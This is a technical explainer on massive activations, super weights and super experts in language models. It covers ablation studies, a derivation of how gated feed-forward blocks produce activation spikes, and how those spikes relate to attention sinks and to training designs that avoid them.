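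To test an expert's importance, they skip it whenever the router selects it. As a control, they skip the same number of randomly chosen experts, either from anywhere in the model or from the same layers as the super experts. The table shows the same-layer control.

| Model | Experts removed | Average score, intact | Super experts removed | Random experts removed | WikiText-2 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
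| Qwen3-30B-A3B, answering directly | 3 of 6,144 | 70.22% | 55.00% | 70.21% | 8.70 → 59.86 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 | 60.27% | 43.90% | 60.18% | 6.31 → 10.75 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 of 256 | 67.84% | 49.38% | 67.68% | 3.84 → 6.23 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasoning first | 3 of 6,144 | 69.37% | 4.02% | 68.97% | 8.70 → 59.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 of 15,677 | 75.64% | 1.81% | 75.51% | 3.33 → 5.18 |

The top three rows show averages over nine tests, most of them multiple-choice. The other two rows show averages over five harder tests of science, maths and programming, where the model writes out its reasoning before answering.

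Two of the results are for Qwen3 with the same three experts removed. It kept most of its score when it answered directly and almost none when it had to reason first. The same difference appears within the nine tests. Accuracy fell from 79.50% to 76.05% on ARC-Easy, where the model picks an option, and from 89.61% to 42.38% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that need several steps.

DeepSeek-R1 is the clearest example of perplexity understating damage. It went from solving 97.6% of the problems in MATH-500 to 4%, and its scores on two sets of competition problems (AIME 2024 and 2025) fell to zero. Yet its perplexity rose only from 3.33 to 5.18, which would normally suggest a somewhat weaker model. When Llama 7B collapsed, its perplexity was in the hundreds or thousands.

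This is most likely because a perplexity test gives the model real text at every position and measures only how well it predicts the next token. When the model generates its own text, each mistake becomes part of the text it has to continue. R1's sample answer starts with broken but recognisable sentences about the problem and ends by repeating "the". The researchers found that nearly every MATH-500 answer repeated itself like this until it reached the length limit. This would also explain why R1 scored 5.05% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test on which guessing gives about 25%, since an answer that never names an option can't be right by chance.

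The random controls are reassuring but imperfect for DeepSeek-R1. Five of its ten super experts are shared experts, which process every token. A randomly chosen expert handles only the few tokens that the router sends to it, so removing it is a mild intervention. Matching the number of experts and their layers doesn't correct for this difference, and a fairer control would have removed five other shared experts. The objection doesn't apply to Qwen3 or Mixtral, which have no shared experts.

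In Qwen3, the researchers also confirmed the link with massive activations. Removing the super expert in one layer eliminated that layer's contribution to them, and removing all three super experts eliminated them entirely. The researchers found the same three experts in the base model and in three versions with further training, and on English, Chinese, maths and code texts.

They then narrowed the search from experts to weights and traced three in Qwen3, at [940, 711], [940, 59] and [940, 423]. Each super expert contains one, and all three write to channel 940. Removing them made the model repeat "Wait, no, that's not" instead of solving an equation. This agrees with what Wesel saw after removing one weight from each of the same experts.

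The two studies disagree about what goes wrong. The super experts paper proposes that the damaged model loses the ability to stop generating text. This is based partly on a sparse autoencoder, a tool for splitting activations into more interpretable features, trained on Llama-3.2-1B. The features most closely linked with the super weights' neuron responded strongly to the end-of-text token. Wesel found the reverse in Qwen3. At ordinary settings, the damaged model often ended its message immediately, and the probability of the end marker rose by 16%. To get any text to examine, he had to raise the sampling temperature to 2.0, which makes unlikely tokens more common.

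Removing the weights apparently makes the model stop too early in one test and too late in another, so "regulating length" isn't yet a convincing account of what they do. Both results may still be accurate, because they come from different prompts and settings.

### Candidates that did not matter

In the three other mixture-of-experts models that Wesel tested, the candidate weights were false alarms.

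Wesel reported this in a post on the blog of Ceramic, an AI company, and his evidence is weaker than the super experts study's. Besides reading the models' output, he tested them on 570 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, using ten questions from each of its 57 subjects. For a model that gets 70% right, sampling error alone is about 4 percentage points either way, so he reports only whole-number scores. He also used the candidates from a single prompt, to show that one prompt can give false candidates.

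MMLU accuracy is a lenient measure here because Wesel took the most probable of the letters A, B, C and D as the answer, even if all four were very unlikely. Qwen3 still scored above chance without its super weights, although its chat answers were nonsense. A good MMLU score alone therefore wouldn't have shown that the other three models still worked, and their coherent text is better evidence.

Even so, the result doesn't show that those models can work without their massive activations. Activation spikes remained after the removal, and if these included a model's massive activations, there was no reason to expect the model to break. In Qwen3, by contrast, the super experts paper confirmed that removing the three experts eliminated the massive activations.

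A search that tests only single weights may also miss a mixture-of-experts model's dependence on a neuron or an expert. Mixtral's massive activations occupy two channels, and one weight in a down-projection writes to only one of them. Zeroing that weight would leave the massive activation in the other channel intact, whereas removing Mixtral's one super expert lowered its average accuracy by more than a quarter.

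Some spikes seem to be harmless. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* tests three experts with extreme outputs in Qwen3's last layer, where Wesel had left the spikes unexplored. Removing these experts raised perplexity from 8.70 to 8.71 and didn't make the model's reasoning repetitive. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, removing two such experts from a late layer raised perplexity from 6.31 to 6.32. In Qwen3, the set of late experts with extreme outputs also varied with the text, unlike the set of super experts. These results support the rule of checking that a spike starts a massive activation before treating its source as important.

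Wesel suggests that Qwen3 was the exception because of how its training balanced load across experts. Mixture-of-experts training usually includes a load-balancing penalty, which discourages the router from sending too many tokens to the same expert. According to Wesel, the other models' training applies the penalty to each small batch of text separately, while Qwen3's applies it to the whole training batch. An expert in Qwen3 can then receive far more tokens than the others in one small batch, as long as usage evens out across the whole batch, so experts specialise more and a single weight might become indispensable.

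Wesel calls this his best hypothesis but didn't test it, which would mean training large models both ways. He also suggests that a different training algorithm may explain why Moonlight, one of the other models, has no super weights. Mixtral is a problem for the load-balancing theory if the theory is meant to cover experts as well as weights. Mixtral came out more than a year before the 2025 paper on whole-batch balancing that Wesel cites, and it depends heavily on one expert out of 256.

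## How a feed-forward block produces the high activation

Removing a super weight shows that the model depends on it, but not how one weight can add hundreds or thousands to the residual stream. The weight can do this only if its hidden unit's activation is already very large. That activation is the product of the unit's gate and up-projection outputs.

### The blocks that add the spike and the blocks that cancel it

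In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun and colleagues (a different team from the one that described massive activations in 2024) followed the three largest channels of the residual stream through every block of several Llama and Qwen models. The values in these channels jump in one or two early blocks, stay almost level through the middle of the model and fall back to normal near the end.

The values that middle blocks add to these channels are typically a hundred to a thousand times smaller than the spike. Late blocks then cancel the spike by adding values of about the same size with the opposite sign.

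The table counts attention and feed-forward blocks separately, starting from 1, so odd numbers are attention blocks and even numbers are feed-forward blocks.

| Model | Total blocks | Blocks that add the spike | Blocks that cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64 | 4 | 62 |
| Llama 2 13B | 80 | 8 | 78, 79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56 | 8, 10 | 54, 55 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 96 | 10 | 90, 92, 94, 95 |
| Qwen3 8B | 72 | 14 | 70, 72 |
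| Qwen3 14B | 80 | 14 | 79 |

Block 4 of Llama 2 7B and block 8 of Llama 2 13B are the feed-forward blocks that contain the two models' super weights.

Every block that adds a spike is a feed-forward block, but some of the cancelling blocks are attention blocks, including the only one in Qwen3 14B. Researchers therefore can't explain how the spike disappears by looking only at down-projections.

### Why the output can grow with the square of the input

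Sun and colleagues explain the jump by treating the feed-forward block as an amplifier for one direction. In the derivation below, h is the normalised vector that enters the block, not the residual stream itself. The vectors g(i) and u(i) are the rows of W_gate and W_up that feed hidden unit i. A dot between two vectors means multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results.

1. Hidden unit i has the value SiLU(g(i)·h) × (u(i)·h).
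2. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged. If it acts almost as the identity on this token, the hidden unit is about (g(i)·h) × (u(i)·h).
3. The down-projection adds up the hidden units, so output channel k is about the sum over i of W_down(k, i) × (g(i)·h) × (u(i)·h).
4. Each term multiplies two entries of h by a fixed number. Collecting the fixed numbers in a matrix U_k gives h′U_k h, where the prime turns a column of numbers into a row. This is called a quadratic form.
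5. The order in which two entries of h are multiplied doesn't matter, so U_k can be averaged with its mirror image. The result is a symmetric matrix S_k, and the output is still h′S_k h.
6. Any symmetric matrix splits into perpendicular directions s(1), s(2) and so on, each of length 1 and each with its own strength λ. These are its eigenvectors and eigenvalues. The output is then the sum of λ(m) × (s(m)·h)² over all the directions.
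7. If one eigenvalue λ is far larger than the rest, only its term matters, and

output channel k ≈ λ × (s·h)²

The last step is to write this in terms of the angle between s and h. The dot product of two vectors is the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them. The length of s is 1, and RMS normalisation without gains gives h a length of √d, where d is the number of channels. So s·h = √d × cos θ, and

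output channel k ≈ λ × d × cos² θ

The paper prints λ × √d × cos θ instead, which leaves out the square. For Llama 2 7B, which has 4,096 channels, a cosine of 0.5 gives 32λ with the printed formula rather than the correct 1,024λ. The steps before the last line and the paper's description of the block as a quadratic amplifier are correct.

The corrected formula also shows why so few tokens have spikes. For a vector in a random direction, cos² θ averages 1/4,096, so the output averages about λ, while a perfectly aligned vector would produce 4,096λ.

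Measurements on Llama 2 7B support this account. The matrices U_k are unusually large only for the channels with massive activations, and only in the blocks that add or cancel them. For those channels, one eigenvalue of S_k is orders of magnitude larger than the others. Sun and colleagues also found very large down-projection weights for certain hidden units, whose gate and up rows point in nearly the same direction.

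That alignment is what lets one eigenvalue dominate. For a single hidden unit, S_k has only two eigenvalues that can differ from zero:

½ × W_down(k, i) × ‖g(i)‖ × ‖u(i)‖ × (c + 1) and ½ × W_down(k, i) × ‖g(i)‖ × ‖u(i)‖ × (c − 1)

Here c is the cosine of the angle between the two rows. If the rows are perpendicular, c is 0 and the eigenvalues are equal in size with opposite signs. If they point the same way, c is 1, the second eigenvalue is 0 and the first is at its largest.

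The channels with massive activations also share nearly the same direction s, so a token that triggers one triggers them all, in nearly fixed proportions. A single hidden unit feeding all these channels would produce this pattern. If neuron 7890 alone produces the two largest massive activations in Llama 2 7B (2,557 and −1,507 on average), its weights to channels 1415 and 2533 should have opposite signs and differ in size by a factor of about 1.7. Anyone with the weights can check this without running the model.

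### Why the first token triggers it

The first token can attend only to itself, so the first attention block applies the same matrix to that token's normalised vector whatever text follows. According to Sun and colleagues, this steers nearly every first token towards the direction s.

To test the idea, researchers put each token in a model's vocabulary at the start of the text. In Llama 2 7B, 31,887 of 32,000 tokens produced a spike there, and the lowest share among seven models was 98.4%. Most of the exceptions were rare characters whose starting vectors had hardly changed during training. The tokens that produced a spike at the start rarely did so in later positions.

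The high activation arises in a similar way at full stops and line breaks. At these tokens, several early attention heads attend mostly to the token itself, so the computation resembles the one for a first token.

### A gate is not required

Engineers who work on training stability also see SwiGLU's squaring as a source of extreme values. *PowLU* (2026) points out that SwiGLU approaches x² for large inputs and proposes a replacement that grows more slowly. *Accurate INT8 Training Through Dynamic Block-Level Fallback* (2025) reports that extreme activations reach several hundred to several thousand in models with gated blocks, but no more than 127 in GPT-2-style models.

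However, that comparison is between existing models that differ in more than the gate. In some of their training experiments, Sun and colleagues changed only the feed-forward design:

| Feed-forward design | Perplexity | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | 10.1 | 3,818 |
| Two matrices with GELU, no gate | 10.1 | 3,369 |
| One linear layer | 12.5 | 688 |
| Replaced by more attention | 10.8 | 637 |

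GELU, like SiLU, leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged. The output of a block with GELU and no gate therefore grows roughly in proportion to a large input, not with its square, yet its largest activation was almost as large as with SwiGLU. Quadratic growth describes how SwiGLU models produce their spikes, but it doesn't explain why trained transformers have spikes at all.

*Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports that matching gate and up rows become more aligned during training, with the cosine between them rising steadily. It attributes this to weight decay, which keeps shrinking every weight slightly. Weight decay may well align the rows, but large spikes don't require it. When Sun and colleagues trained their baseline without weight decay, the largest activation rose to 12,275.

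### One input channel as the trigger

Step 2 of the derivation assumes that SiLU acts almost as the identity. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this in six models by comparing the vector of all gate values on the first token before and after SiLU. If SiLU changed nothing, the cosine between the two vectors and the ratio of their norms would both be 1.

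They also propose that a single channel of the normalised input controls whether the spike appears, which is a simpler trigger than a direction in the whole input vector. They call this channel the massive activation gating channel. Layers, channels and hidden units in this table are numbered from zero.

| Model | Cosine | Length ratio | Layer | Gating channel | Sign that triggers the spike | Main hidden units |
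|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.81 | 1 | 310 | positive | 10411, 7890 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.92 | 0.77 | 1 | 717 | positive | 2427, 198 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.86 | 0.62 | 1 | 894 | positive | 1417 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2 | 2 | negative | 0, 2 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.30 | 0.12 | 4 | 4626 | negative | 11696, 1368 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.23 | 0.16 | 1 | 1395 | negative | 5601, 3295, 3750 |

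Mao and colleagues conclude that the assumption approximately holds only for LLaMA-2-7B. They set no cutoff, and DeepSeek-R1-8B comes close to LLaMA-2-7B, but the assumption clearly doesn't hold for QwQ and Qwen2.5.

A block can fail this test and still produce a quadratic spike, because the test covers every hidden unit, while the assumption needs to hold only for the one or few units that produce the spike. Suppose one unit has a gate value of 20 and the other 8,191 have −1. SiLU leaves the 20 unchanged, but the length ratio is only 0.34 because SiLU shrinks the others.

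The theorem in Mao and colleagues' account avoids the assumption. It holds every other input channel fixed and asks what happens to the block's output as channel i, with value x, becomes very large:

output ≈ x² × (α(1) × ω(1) + α(2) × ω(2) + … + α(m) × ω(m))

Here m is the number of hidden units, and ω(j) is column j of the down-projection, rescaled to length 1. The coefficient α(j) is

W_gate(j, i) × W_up(j, i) × (length of column j of W_down)

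if W_gate(j, i) is positive, and zero otherwise. The paper's main text has a single entry of the matrix where the column should be, but the appendix has the correct version.

As x grows, unit j's gate value approaches x × W_gate(j, i) plus a constant. SiLU passes this value nearly unchanged if the weight is positive and outputs nearly zero if it is negative. The up-projection also grows in proportion to x, so its product with the gate grows with x² in the units with positive weights. The output is then a fixed mixture of down-projection columns. If the channel triggers the spike when it is very negative, the units with negative gate weights are active instead.

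### The numbers for LLaMA-3.2-1B

LLaMA-3.2-1B has 2,048 channels and 8,192 hidden units in each feed-forward block. Mao and colleagues gave it sequences of five randomly chosen tokens so that meaning could not affect the results. In one sequence, the first token was the Czech word "stejně". At the input to the feed-forward block in layer 1, this token had a value of 8.807 in channel 894 and values below 2 in magnitude in every other channel. The four later tokens had values of 0.814, −0.763, 0.335 and 1.029 in channel 894, and none of them produced a spike.

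For channel 894, almost all of the mixture comes from hidden unit 1417, which accounts for 99.98% of the sum of the squared coefficients. The angle between the predicted output and column 1417 of the down-projection is about a third of a degree.

The largest outputs are near 400. Since 8.8² is about 77, the combined coefficient for the largest output channel would be about 5.2. Suppose unit 1417's gate and up weights for channel 894 are both 2 and its down-projection weight is 1.3. An input of 8.8 then gives 17.6 × 17.6 × 1.3, or about 403. The last token's input of 1.029 gives 4.9 with the same weights once SiLU is included. An input 8.6 times as large therefore produces an output 82 times as large.

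Activation tracing had already led to the same hidden unit: the four weights that the super experts paper traced in this model are all in column 1417. Because tracing uses recorded activations and the coefficients come directly from the weights, their agreement is good evidence that unit 1417 is the right one.

The published super weight for LLaMA-2-7B is in column 7890. The table lists both that column and column 10411. The two columns have similar shapes, so both units could contribute to the same spikes. Ranking the products that make up the spike would show how much unit 10411 contributes.

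### Testing the channel with random inputs

To test whether channel 894 can trigger the spike by itself, Mao and colleagues fed the block random numbers instead of a real token's vector. They drew the numbers from a Pareto distribution, which produces a few values much larger than the rest, and gave each a random sign. Swapping the largest number into channel 894 produced massive activations in the output, but swapping it into channel 0 or channel 1742 did not.

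The controls use the same random numbers, so the difference comes from the position of the largest one. The controls cover only two of the 2,047 other channels, but a score calculated from the weights covers every channel. The score measures how strongly an input channel's coefficients concentrate on one hidden unit, from 0 for an even spread to 9.011 for complete concentration. Channel 894 had the highest score, 9.009, and the average was 2.908.

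Mao and colleagues also varied how extreme the random numbers were, and the largest output ranged from about 40 to about 400. This confirms that a larger value in channel 894 produces a larger spike, but not that the spike grows with the square of that value.

A second experiment complicates the claim that this channel controls the spike. It overwrote channel 894 on the first token of ten ordinary sentences and measured how much attention that token received in the next block (its strength as an attention sink). With the channel at its normal value of 8.81, the token received 89% of the attention. This share barely changed at values down to −2.5, including zero, but fell to 46% at −7.5 and below, where the massive activations also disappeared.

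A large value in channel 894 is enough to trigger a spike in a random input, but the real first token apparently remains an attention sink when that channel is set to zero. One explanation is that the token's other channels also push unit 1417's gate open, and only a strongly negative value in channel 894 can shut it. Another is that setting the channel to zero makes the spike much smaller, but the spike still dominates the token's vector after normalisation. Measuring the spike with channel 894 at zero would distinguish these explanations.

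The evidence for a single channel is also weaker in QwQ-32B. Several of the input channels that differed most between the first and second tokens already held massive activations from earlier layers. Mao and colleagues skipped these and chose the channel with the next largest difference. That channel may be the right trigger for the block in layer 4, but the first spike must have started in an earlier layer.

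### Normalisation before the block

The input to the block also depends on the learned gains in the normalisation step. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied these gains in Qwen3-4B, where the spike appears in layer 7. After normalisation, the first token's vector was about as long as other tokens' vectors in earlier layers, but much longer in layer 7.

RMS normalisation gives every token's vector the same length before the gains are applied. The difference in length afterwards must therefore come from the gains, and Shi and colleagues found that the first token's values were concentrated in channels with large gains. The feed-forward block then amplified the first token's vector further.

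A gain can have a large effect because the gate and the up-projection both take the normalised vector as input. If one channel causes the spike, tripling its gain triples both outputs and makes their product nine times as large.

Shi and colleagues also removed each part of layer 7 in turn. Removing the normalisation step made the spike much smaller. When they removed the feed-forward block, large values still appeared in the middle of the model but faded in deeper layers. They conclude that the feed-forward block generates and sustains the spike, while the normalisation step regulates its size.

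The experiment is evidence that normalisation plays a role, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the gains, because removing the whole step also removes the division by the root mean square. A cleaner test would keep the division and set only the largest gains to a typical value.

This finding is compatible with the quadratic account. Sun and colleagues omit the gains from their formula because multiplying the columns of W_gate and W_up by the gains gives the same result. U_k then includes the gains, so a direction that looks like a property of the feed-forward weights comes partly from the normalisation step.

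Findings on where the spike starts differ more for newer Llama models. Shi and colleagues put it in layer 6 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 7 of the instruction-tuned version, while Mao and colleagues find it in the second layer of DeepSeek-R1-8B, which is built on a Llama model. The first token's vector in Llama 3.1 keeps growing after the layer Shi and colleagues identify, so the layer found may depend on whether one looks for the first jump or the strongest amplification.

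### What counts as the origin

For LLaMA-3.2-1B, these findings fit together as a chain. The token's position and the early attention blocks shape its vector, normalisation divides and rescales it, the gate and up rows of unit 1417 respond to it, and column 1417 of the down-projection writes the result to a few channels. If channel 894 supplies most of the input, then for output channel k

spike ≈ W_down(k, 1417) × W_gate(1417, 894) × W_up(1417, 894) × gain(894)² × n(894)²

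where n(894) is the channel's value after the division but before the gain.

The spike is a product of the factors in this formula, so setting any of them to zero removes it. Ablating each factor in turn would give the same result, so ablation can't identify one factor as the origin. If removing a down-projection weight removes the spike, this shows that the weight is necessary but doesn't make it the sole cause.

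Activation tracing starts from the output and works back one step, so it stops at the down-projection. Stopping there is also practical, because zeroing W_down(k, 1417) removes everything that unit 1417 sends to channel k, whatever made the unit's activation large. Zeroing the unit's gate weight for channel 894 removes only that channel's contribution, and the overwriting experiment suggests that the other channels may be enough to make the activation large.

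The down-projection column determines which channels spike and in what proportions. The gate and up rows determine which input vectors cause the spike, and a token's position largely determines whether it has such a vector.

A super weight's location depends partly on the training run, because the architecture and data don't determine which channel carries the spike. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) compared three versions of Pythia-410M that differed only in the random seed used for training. The three channels with the largest activations were 357, 130 and 966 in the first version, 110, 345 and 27 in the second, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. In the first version, those channels were already the top three by about step 4,000 of 143,000.

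The optimiser also helps to keep these weights large. McClendon and colleagues measured how strongly the loss pushed up the weights that write to the largest channels. The raw push was about 0.0001, far below the weight decay of 0.01, so the weights should have shrunk. But the Adam optimiser rescales each weight's gradient by its recent size, which made the push stronger than the decay.

### How to compare the links

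The existing experiments each change a different link in a different model: a down-projection weight in Llama 7B, the input to a block in LLaMA-3.2-1B, and whole components in Qwen3-4B. To compare the links, a researcher would have to change each one in the same model and measure the resulting spike.

Halving each link is more informative than zeroing it. These are the results that the formula predicts:

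| What the researcher halves | Predicted spike | What else changes directly |
|---|---|---|
| One down-projection weight | Half, in one channel | Nothing else in the block's output |
| The gate weight for channel 894 | About half, in every affected channel | Unit 1417's other outputs |
| The up weight for channel 894 | About half, in every affected channel | Unit 1417's other outputs |
| The gain for channel 894 | About a quarter | Inputs to all hidden units, on every token |
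| The normalised value of channel 894 on the first token | About a quarter | Inputs to all hidden units, on that token |

The researcher should measure both the spike itself and the model's performance. Halving Llama 7B's super weight barely changed the model's accuracy, so very different links could look equally unimportant if the researcher measured only accuracy. Restoring the original spike and measuring perplexity on text would show how much of the damage came from the side effects in the last column.

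Transplant experiments would test the effect of each link without the others. Copying the first token's normalised vector to a later token should produce a spike there if the input is sufficient. Moving the large down-projection weight to another row should move the spike to another channel.

Two separate ablations would test whether a single channel triggers the spike. One zeroes unit 1417's gate and up weights for channel 894, and the other zeroes its gate and up weights for all the other channels. If most of the spike remains after the first ablation, the direction that Sun and colleagues describe explains the trigger better than channel 894 alone.

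## What the high activation does, and whether a model needs it

A feed-forward block creates the massive activation, but the activation's effects are easiest to see in the attention blocks. In later layers, many heads send most of their attention to the token that carries it, which makes that token an attention sink. Removing the massive activation from a trained model often ruins the model. Yet researchers have trained models that never develop one and predict text equally well.

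### From spike to attention sink

Two teams worked out most of the steps between the spike and the sink. Sun, Chen and colleagues described the connection in their 2024 study of massive activations, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues gave a more detailed account in 2026.

The first step is RMS normalisation. After normalisation, but before the learned gains are applied, no value in a 4,096-channel vector can be larger than 64 (the square root of 4,096). If two channels are far larger than the rest, they stay large and the others shrink almost to zero.

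Normalisation therefore gives different tokens with massive activations nearly the same vector. Sun, Chen and colleagues measured the four largest values in LLaMA2-7B as 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. Presumably the two largest belong to the first token and the other two to the first full stop or line break. The first pair is more than three times as large as the second, but the ratio within each pair is about 1.7, so normalisation turns both into about 55 and 33. Sun, Canziani and colleagues checked this in the same model by comparing the vectors of such tokens. The vectors differed before the block that adds the spike and pointed in almost the same direction after it.

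Each attention head then multiplies a token's normalised vector by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. One token's query and another token's key determine how much the first attends to the second, and the second token's value is what the first receives. Almost all of a spike token's vector is concentrated in two channels, so its key is close to a fixed mixture of two rows of the key matrix. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that these keys typically span only one or two dimensions, although a head in Llama 2 7B has 128. Their account omits Llama's rotation of queries and keys by position, but this doesn't affect the argument for the first token, whose position never changes.

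The head scores each pair of tokens by the dot product of query and key, and gives each token a share of attention proportional to the exponential of its score. In LLaMA2-7B, Sun, Chen and colleagues found that scores between ordinary tokens were mostly negative, while scores for spike tokens were slightly positive. Suppose a token can attend to 99 ordinary tokens with a score of −5 each and to one spike token with a score of 1. The exponentials are 0.0067 and 2.72, so the spike token gets 80% of the attention.

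This doesn't happen in every head. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, a head has a sink if the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to the fixed spike key than to other keys. They illustrate this with a t-SNE plot of one head that has a sink and one that doesn't. Because t-SNE can distort distances when it reduces many dimensions to two, the plot is weak evidence for a claim about distance.

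### A constant or a gate

The values of spike tokens are nearly constant too. Sun, Chen and colleagues split the attention output for each token into two sums:

attention output = sum of (share × value) over spike tokens + sum of (share × value) over all other tokens

In layers 3, 15 and 30 of LLaMA2-7B, the first sum was almost the same for every later token and very similar across four short prompts. It is called an implicit bias because the model adds a constant that its design doesn't explicitly include.

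Even if the sink's value is constant, the sum can vary with the sink's share of attention. A head that gives the sink 95% of its attention has only 5% left for other tokens, compared with 80% for a head that gives the sink 20%. Sun, Canziani and colleagues therefore see the sink as a gate that reduces what a head brings in from other tokens when that isn't useful. They also observed that heads with sinks give most of their remaining attention to nearby tokens.

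A sink could be both a constant and a gate. If the constant matters, adding a learned constant to the attention output should be enough to replace the sink, but if the gate matters, the replacement has to respond to the current token.

It is less clear how much of a super weight's importance comes from attention sinks. Yu and colleagues explain that importance by the massive activation and the suppression of stopwords, and neither explanation involves attention. But the super weight creates most of the massive activation, which helps create the sink, so removing the weight might weaken the sink.

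Normalisation complicates this argument. Suppose the spike in Llama 7B is 1,000 and the root mean square of the other channels is 0.5. Normalisation would then reduce the spike to 63.97. Halving the super weight, which supplies three quarters of the spike, would lower the spike to about 625 before normalisation, but its normalised value would still be 63.92. This could explain why halving the weight hardly affected accuracy.

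However, removing the weight altogether does ruin the model, even though it would still leave a spike of 250 and a normalised value of about 63.5. If these illustrative numbers are roughly right, the first token's vector changes too little to account for the collapse. The restoration test supports this only in part. Yu and colleagues reported that putting the massive activation back recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the activation contributes substantially but does not explain the whole loss. Measuring the first token's share of attention before and after removing the weight would show whether the sinks survive.

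### Training models without the spike

Sun, Chen and colleagues tested whether a model still develops massive activations when it has another way to produce a constant. They gave each attention head in GPT-2 an extra key k′ and an extra value v′, both learned in training:

attention output = softmax(query · [all keys, k′] / √d) × [all values, v′]

Here d is the length of a key. Each head can attend to k′ as if k′ were an extra token that is the same in every text.

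The paper compares this model with a standard GPT-2 and a GPT-2 that has a learned sink token at the start of every text. Each was trained on about 2 billion tokens, and all three scored 3.04. The paper calls this perplexity, but it is probably the average loss, which would make the perplexity about 21. Only the model with the extra keys and values had no massive activations. Most of its attention went to the extra keys, even in the first layer, so it still had sinks but didn't need a real token to serve as one.

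Three other changes didn't prevent massive activations: fixing the extra key and value at zero, adding a learned constant to the attention output, and adding an extra learned entry to the queries and keys. The failure of the learned constant counts against the idea that a constant is all the model needs.

Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the experiment with more training and a second architecture. In GPT-2, the extra keys and values again made the largest activations much smaller, but the model did worse on HellaSwag throughout training. In a Llama-style model with a billion parameters, they didn't work:

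| Change to the 1B model | Largest activation | Median activation | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,416 | 0.8 | 50.3% |
| Extra keys and values | 1,512 | 3.1 | 49.6% |
| DynamicTanh | 47 | 1.8 | 49.9% |
| Weight rescaling | 235 | 0.2 | 52.5% |
| Extra keys and values, weight rescaling | 158 | 0.7 | 52.0% |
| DynamicTanh, weight rescaling | 45 | 1.3 | 50.3% |

DynamicTanh replaces normalisation with a curve that squashes each channel separately. Weight rescaling keeps the variance of the weights near a target during training. The table gives one result for each design, so differences of less than a percentage point may be noise.

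The results also show a weakness in the usual definition of a massive activation. By the figures in the table, an activation of 235 counts as massive in the model with weight rescaling because it is 1,175 times the median, but one of 1,512 does not count in the model with extra keys and values, because it is only 488 times the median and the definition requires 1,000. Owen and colleagues still list that model as having massive activations, which seems more sensible.

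Attention remained concentrated on a few tokens in all of these models, including those without normalisation. Sun, Chen and colleagues had suggested that normalisation may be pivotal in producing this pattern. That may be true in LLaMA2-7B, but a model can evidently learn the pattern without normalisation.

### Separating spikes from sinks

Sun, Canziani and colleagues tried to remove spikes and sinks separately in the 7-billion-parameter training runs described earlier. The sink ratio in this table measures how common sinks are among the attention heads.

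| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Variant that normalises inputs only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate for each head, computed from the current vector | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Gate for each channel, computed from the current vector | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
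| Fixed gate for each head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Training loss only from position 1,024 onwards | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Changing the normalisation made the spikes much smaller but left the sinks in place. An extra normalisation step limits how much a block can add to the residual stream at once. DynamicTanh doesn't divide all channels by a shared value, so a few huge channels can't shrink the others. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the DynamicTanh model still used the first token as its sink without relying on a spike.

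Gated attention, which Qiu and colleagues proposed in 2025, removed nearly all the sinks and made the spikes much smaller. The gate multiplies attention output by a learned factor that depends on the current token's vector, so a head can reduce its contribution without a sink. Fixed gates and gates that depended only on position left the sink ratio above 40%. A gate computed from the original token vector, before any layer had processed it, gave a ratio of 31.1%. A gate worked best when it could respond to the context, which is good evidence for the gate interpretation.

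Leaving the first 1,024 positions out of the training loss had the opposite effect to changing the normalisation. The sink ratio fell from 46% to 13%, but the largest activation grew tenfold. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help with predictions from short contexts. If the spikes only serve to create sinks, their growth is hard to explain.

Using smaller heads, with 8 dimensions each instead of 128, also removed most sinks. The sink ratio fell to 4.1%, but perplexity rose to 11.3. How a design removes sinks therefore matters, because smaller heads also reduce the total capacity of the attention blocks.

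Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that spikes and sinks can each be suppressed without harming language modelling. Their perplexity figures support this, but perplexity can miss other declines in performance, such as the lower HellaSwag scores of Owen and colleagues' GPT-2. Because perplexity is an average, it can also hide worse predictions at the start of a text. This is a particular concern for the model whose training loss excluded those positions.

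According to McClendon and colleagues, two other projects support the same conclusion. In 2025, Park and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens using a different optimiser from Adam, and the model did not develop the usual activation outliers. In 2026, Chen and colleagues weakened the gradients that pass through attention values, which suppressed massive activations but did not remove attention sinks.

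A trained model can therefore depend on a massive activation even though the task doesn't require one. The ablation result is still useful for compressing or editing that model, but it is little evidence of how another model has to work.

### Released models that barely need their massive activations

Even among finished models, the amount of dependence varies. Owen and colleagues repeated the earlier zero and mean replacements in a much wider range of models. Replacing massive activations with their means again did almost no harm, but the effect of setting them to zero differed enormously. These are some of their WikiText perplexities:

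| Model | Unchanged | Massive activations set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 4.99 | 26,200,000 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 |
| OLMo-7B | 7.14 | 15,550 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 |
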